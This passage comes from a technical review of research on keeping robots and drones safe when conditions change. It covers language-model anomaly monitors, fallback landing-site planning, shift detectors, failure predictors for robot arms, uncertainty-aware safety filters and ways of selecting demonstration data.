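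Only experiments can show how often the language model's answer is right. Given text descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might meet, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning caught 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and flagged 10 per cent of the harmless ones. But it took 19 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow for a planner that looks four seconds ahead. The researchers flew a real quadrotor with the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took about 3 seconds. On the air-taxi scenes, that model caught 82 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and flagged 28 per cent of the harmless ones. Newer models reply faster, but engineers still have to trade accuracy against speed. The researchers left the question of what happens when a reply comes late to future work.

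The real quadrotor diverted when another drone occupied its landing site, and it carried on when the only anomaly was an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground. These flights show that the parts work together, but they covered too few scenarios to estimate a failure rate.

The fast stage did well on the air-taxi descriptions. A small embedding model with 110 million parameters classified 93 per cent of scenes correctly, against 86 per cent for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, though its normal examples included nearly every ordinary object in the test. Images from a driving simulator, with stop signs on billboards and a truck carrying traffic lights, were harder. Given perfect lists of the objects in each image, the best embedding model had a balanced accuracy of 0.95, which is the average of the share of anomalies it caught and the share of normal scenes it accepted. When an actual object detector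 supplied the lists, mean accuracy was 0.70 at best, because the detector sometimes described real stop signs as pictures of stop signs. The researchers attribute this to the simulator's artificial graphics, but the result still shows that a perception system's errors can pass into the language-based monitor meant to supervise it.

### Generating a fallback

AESOP can only choose among recovery sets prepared in advance, and a landing site that was safe at design time may have people on it today. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced FORTRESS, which finds specific fallback sites during operation. Engineers still write general strategies, such as landing a drone on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, marks suitable roofs in the camera image,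 and the drone stores their coordinates. Another model lists broad kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, an embedding model compares the drone's surroundings with this list, and a planner looks for a route that stays at least a fixed distance from anything dangerous and ends at a stored site.

Doing the slow steps before an alarm lets the drone respond faster when one comes. On the drone's hardware, finding sites took about 6 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, the safety check took 0.01 seconds and route planning took 1.3 seconds on average. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers about 3 metres in that time.

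Ganai and colleagues report that their embedding method recognises danger more accurately than a reasoning model does when asked directly. This is true of the best embedding model on each dataset, but which model is best varies by dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy on invented driving scenes and on data from a four-legged robot walking through a room under construction.

| Method | Driving scenes | Four-legged robot |
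|---|---|---|
| Embeddings: Voyage AI | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Embeddings: Qwen2 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Embeddings: OpenAI | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Direct question: o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Direct question: o4-mini | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Despite their good score on the driving scenes, OpenAI's embeddings did worse on the real robot than asking either reasoning model directly. Qwen2, the best model on the robot, still missed 18 per cent of the dangerous scenes, while o4-mini missed none but rejected 30 per cent of the safe ones. Asking a reasoning model took about 3 seconds per question, which is too slow for checking many points along a route.

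In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe route to a roof in more than 90 per cent of trials. A planner adapted from AESOP flew too close to hazards such as a fire engine and a rooftop party, because it avoided collisions but didn't account for what the objects were. Another planner, which kept well away from every object, often found no route at all. FORTRESS failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. Fallback-Safe MPC would not fly any further in that situation, because it requires a complete escape route before each step. FORTRESS plans its route only after the alarm, which makes it more flexible but means it can't guarantee that a route exists.

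Other methods keep a formal check but need more information in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states a robot could soon reach and switches to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. Ganai and colleagues object that such calculations require a precise model of the surroundings and an explicit definition of failure, and a robot in an open city may have neither.

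*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies the combination of a fast alarm and a slower model to ships, where regulation may limit how freely a robot can improvise. A draft code of the International Maritime Organization would require an autonomous vessel to recognise when it has left the conditions it was designed for, enter a predefined fallback and notify its operator. The operator must be able to override the vessel immediately, and the vessel may not change its voyage plan without approval. The proposed system, Semantic Lookout, therefore limits a vision-language model to a set of short routes already confined to navigable water. Using camera images, the model selects one cautious manoeuvre from this set or holds the ship's position. It can still pick the wrong route, but not one that crosses land, and its choice only has to keep the ship safe until a human takes over.

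## How should robots handle shifts that last a whole task, and learn from the data they collect?

A fallback protects a robot at the moment one component fails. But a change in conditions often lasts for a whole flight, and so do the errors it causes. The third research question is about these lasting errors.

Standard test figures hide them by treating every image as an independent draw. Suppose a drone's detector misses obstacles in 2 per cent of frames, averaged over all weather, and that five misses in a row cause a crash. If misses were independent, the probability of missing five given frames would be 0.02^5, or about 3 in a billion. Now suppose that every miss happens in rain and that one trip in ten is rainy. The average is still 2 per cent, but the miss rate in rain is 20 per cent, and the probability becomes

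0.1 × 0.2^5 = 0.000032,

which is 10,000 times as high. Even this is optimistic, because successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses an object once will probably miss it again.

Sinha and colleagues want methods that distinguish persistent errors from sporadic ones. In 2022, they considered it a largely open problem to detect harmful shifts during a task, with a proven guarantee and without assuming independent samples.

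### Gradual change across many trips

Five of the paper's authors had already worked on an easier version of this problem. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, treat each episode as one sample and look for gradual change from one episode to the next. After each episode, a small neural network receives one image from it and one from an earlier episode, in random order, and guesses which is newer. If conditions haven't changed, the guess is right half the time, however good the network is. A run of correct guesses is therefore evidence of a shift. With S_n correct guesses after n episodes, the strength of the evidence is

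M_n = e^(S_n) / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

M_n starts at 1, and without a shift its expected value stays at 1. A standard theorem then implies that an alarm set to sound when M_n reaches 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment. Each correct guess multiplies M_n by 1.46 and each wrong guess by 0.54, so reaching 100 takes at least 13 episodes, even if every guess is right.

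In a flight simulator test with an aircraft taxiing along a runway as day turned to evening, the alarm came after 14.5 episodes on average, compared with 37 and 161 for two older methods of the same type. Two false alarms occurred in 300 trials without a shift. Luo and colleagues also tested a real robot that floats across a table to imitate a docking spacecraft. After each episode, they placed another white strip over the docking target. The alarm came at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. Neither older method raised an alarm before that failure.

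The method uses only one image per episode because several unusual images from the same trip may be no stronger evidence than one. Fallback-Safe MPC likewise calibrates on one score per run to avoid correlated samples. Because it samples once per episode, the alarm can alert a company to drifting conditions but can't warn an aircraft in mid-flight. It also responds to any detectable change in the images, harmful or not, and doesn't identify the cause. Luo and colleagues reply that monitoring task success may give a warning too late, since a bolt can loosen gradually without any effect and then suddenly fall out.

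### Monitoring a single task

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, which works within an episode. It is designed for robot arms whose policies generate a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then generate a new sequence. Successive sequences overlap in time, and in normal operation the overlapping parts agree. A policy that is about to fail may switch back and forth, for example between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

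Since these policies choose at random among good options, two single plans can differ harmlessly. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans at each step and measures the statistical distance D between the old and new batches where they overlap. It adds up these distances,

η_t = D_1 + D_2 + … + D_t,

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 95 per cent of the totals from successful runs. Calibration treats each complete run as one sample, so correlation within a run doesn't invalidate the result. For runs like the calibration runs, the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent. There is no matching limit on missed failures, which would require recordings of failures.

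A robot that steadily does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place, passes this check. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, but this delay matters less here because a robot that isn't making progress rarely needs to be stopped immediately.

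The researchers tested policies on three simulated tasks (pushing a T-shaped block, closing a box and covering an object) and on pushing a real chair. They changed the objects' sizes or positions to cause failures. When the box-closing policy behaved erratically, the consistency check caught 99 per cent of failures and the vision-language model caught 77 per cent. In tests where most failures involved steady but wrong behaviour, the consistency check caught only 44 per cent, and the two detectors together caught 93 per cent. With the real chair, the consistency check caught 8 of 10 failures and the vision-language model caught 9. Together they caught all 10 and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

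Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel caught more than 97 per cent of failures overall, and 18 per cent more than either detector alone. The gain depends on the mix of failures. For erratic failures in box-closing, adding the vision-language model raised detection by only one percentage point, while the share of successful runs that passed without an alarm fell from 94 to 87 per cent.

The same experiment supports the paper's distinction between unfamiliar and harmful inputs. The policy still closed 41 per cent of the boxes with altered dimensions, but three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the images looked raised an alarm in all of these successful runs.

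Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to give earlier warnings with FIPER, a system from the Technical University of Munich. It raises an alarm only if the robot's recent observations, as encoded by the policy's own image encoder, are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are also widely scattered. On five tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, against 0.68 for Sentinel's consistency check. Its alarms came after 30 per cent of the time allowed, compared with 42 per cent for Sentinel's check. The comparison left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so it doesn't show that FIPER is better than the complete Sentinel system. FIPER also flagged 35 per cent of successful runs, which is too many for a household robot that stops at every alarm.

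Römer and colleagues also criticize Sentinel's running total because failed runs usually last longer, so their totals grow larger even if the policy isn't especially erratic. In their tests, running totals could improve accuracy but delayed the alarm, while judging each step separately wrongly flagged most successful runs. FIPER adds up scores over a short window of recent steps. This is a practical way to separate persistent errors from sporadic ones, although the researchers chose the window length that worked best on the test tasks. Like Sentinel, FIPER has a proven limit on false alarms but not on missed failures, so neither provides the guarantee that Sinha and colleagues asked for.

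### Staying where the models work

Some shifts come from the robot's own behaviour, and the fourth question is whether it can avoid them. The paper's drone, whose models of other aircraft come from slow, cautious flights, could save aggressive manoeuvres for conditions it has plenty of data on. It would then need fewer fallbacks and could use a simpler monitor. But its planner would have to estimate how reliable the models will be in states the drone hasn't reached.

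*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds this estimate into a safety filter, a program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones. The filter, UNISafe, uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change after an action. These predictions can make an unsafe action look safe. In one simulation, a car drove towards a hazard missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

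UNISafe trains several networks to make the same prediction and measures how much they disagree. Let ℓ(z) be a safety margin that is negative when the predicted state z is a known kind of failure, and let u be the disagreement. The new margin is

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold set on familiar data. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative and the state counts as a failure, even if the predicted state looks safe. The filter then estimates the lowest margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If a proposed action would bring that value close to zero or below, the filter substitutes the safest action it knows.

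The researchers tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Earlier filter, known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with random noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

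The last version failed least often but was so cautious that it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. The standard version separates disagreement caused by missing data from ordinary randomness, so it interferes less when only the outcome varies. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the earlier filter.

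Seo and colleagues cite the 2022 paper and use its terms to describe a limit of their own method, UNISafe. It offers a statistical assurance only at component level, for recognising unfamiliar predictions, not for the safety of the whole robot. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. UNISafe can therefore keep an arm from creating an unfamiliar situation, but it can't prevent one that arises from the environment, such as nightfall. A robot that always avoids unfamiliar situations also never collects the data it would need to become competent in them. Seo and colleagues suggest using the same uncertainty measure to guide safe exploration, but leave this to future work.

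### Choosing data for retraining

The fifth question is how to use varied operational data, and the paper's arm with ten household tasks shows why the average score is a poor guide. Suppose one version of the arm succeeds 95 per cent of the time on nine tasks and 50 per cent on sweeping, while another succeeds 88 per cent of the time on all ten. The first has the better average, 90.5 per cent. But for a customer who uses the arm for sweeping half the time, and for the other tasks otherwise, it succeeds 72.5 per cent of the time and the second version 88 per cent. If L_i is the arm's error on task i, engineers can choose the policy that minimises

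max(L_1, …, L_10)

instead of the average error. This protects customers with unusual habits, at some cost to those who never sweep. Sinha and colleagues also suggest grouping data by episode, so that a drone can learn what different winds have in common and adapt faster to a new one.

The sixth question is which data to collect and keep. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each human demonstration affects a robot arm's success. Their tool is the influence function, which predicts how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining the model. For a demonstration ξ, the influence on the policy's expected success J is

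Ψ(ξ) = −∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ).

Here ℓ(ξ) is the policy's error in imitating the demonstration, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The term −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ) is the direction in which the extra weight would move the policy's parameters, and ∇J indicates whether that would make success more or less likely.

Nobody can calculate ∇J directly, because it depends on the physics of the robot's surroundings. Agia and colleagues therefore estimate Ψ from test runs. For each run, they add up the demonstration's influence on every action the robot took, then add that sum to the demonstration's score if the run succeeded and subtract it if the run failed. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a low score, and engineers can remove it. They can also use the scores to choose which new demonstrations to add.

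CUPID's headline result, a state-of-the-art policy trained on less than 33 per cent of the data, comes from one simulated task in which two arms move an object. The policy used fewer than 100 of the 300 demonstrations and outperformed the standard published policy, which is ten times as large. This version of CUPID combined the influence score with a separate measure of each demonstration's quality. In a simple lifting task, about 15 per cent of the data was enough, but in a third task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. The benefit of discarding data therefore depends on the task, which may be why the full dataset worked best in Nakamura and colleagues' driving experiment with high-regret scenes.

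Two experiments on a real arm are closer to the paper's concerns. In one, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being lifted. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the camera couldn't see and which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After CUPID selected the data, the policy succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of runs. In the other experiment, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, but the policy had learned to choose the arm's movement partly by the colour of the background. CUPID raised the success rate from 44 to 84 per cent. Adding the quality score hurt performance in both experiments, because it favoured the smoother demonstrations of the wrong strategy.

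Fine-tuning on the selected data also improved π0, a much larger general-purpose robot model. Extensive earlier training evidently hadn't taught π0 to ignore bad demonstrations. But CUPID needs about as much computation as training the policy, and it can only choose among demonstrations that people have already recorded. If nobody had lifted the bin in the demonstrations, filtering them would not have produced a policy that lifts it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, brings Sentinel and CUPID together as ways to make an existing policy more reliable.

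### Deciding what to record next

In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) address the problem of missing demonstrations. Their software divides recordings of a robot's runs into short segments and groups similar segments into behaviours, such as reaching for a bowl. It then maps how often each behaviour leads to another, and eventually to success or failure. An engineer can find a common behaviour that is likely to end in failure, watch its clips and decide which demonstrations to collect. Sinha and Pavone are coauthors, though the paper posted in November 2026 doesn't cite their 2022 agenda.

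In a study with 18 participants, each person analysed 60 runs of each of three real tasks and chose what data to collect next. They used the graph for one of the first two tasks and ordinary videos for the other. For the third task they could use either, and 16 chose the graph. On average, they rated time pressure 40 per cent lower and effort 38 per cent lower with the graph than with videos.

But their decisions were no better. The researchers had already collected 30 extra demonstrations for every option and retrained the policy on each set, so they could compare each choice with the best one. With either display, the chosen options led to success rates about 8 percentage points below the best. In the cooking task, no option improved the policy significantly, so there was no clearly right answer. The graph may be more useful for a fleet that records thousands of runs, too many for anyone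 to watch, but the study didn't test this.

Bauer and colleagues also used the graphs to estimate a robot's progress through its task. On 43 datasets, the average error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 and 0.24 for two estimators based on vision-language models. Their method needs the complete recording, so it can't yet replace Sentinel's vision-language model during a task.

Toyota Research Institute, whose researchers helped write both CUPID and *Behavior Graphs*, describes a similar programme on its *Trustworthy Learning under Uncertainty (TLU)* team page. The programme combines detection of unfamiliar conditions that "compromise downstream behavior", recovery after failure and continual learning.

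This work leaves part of the sixth question open. CUPID and *Behavior Graphs* analyse recordings after the runs have ended, and both require each run to be labelled as a success or failure. Neither helps a small drone decide mid-flight what to store, and such labels provide little information about a fleet that almost never crashes.

### Testing on realistic failures

Sinha and colleagues also called for shared benchmarks with held-out scenarios that resemble the failures a mature robot would meet in use. The experiments above measure closed-loop behaviour, because they record whether a robot completes its task. But the researchers chose the changes by hand, such as resizing a block, rotating a rope or shifting the weight in a bin. In one of the 2026 tasks, Bauer and colleagues left one position of a milk carton out of the training data, then checked whether people noticed the gap. Such tests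 are useful for comparing methods, but they can't show how a robot copes with a problem its designers never thought of.

FIPER's tests already reuse Sentinel's recordings of the T-shaped block and the chair, so the two monitors can be compared on the same failures. Recordings are enough to test whether an alarm comes in time, but not whether the robot would have recovered afterwards, because its recorded actions are fixed. Testing recovery requires a simulator or a real robot. Real trials are expensive, and a small number of them leaves the success rate uncertain. CUPID's 84 per cent success with the book, for example, means 21 successes in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 65 to 94 per cent.
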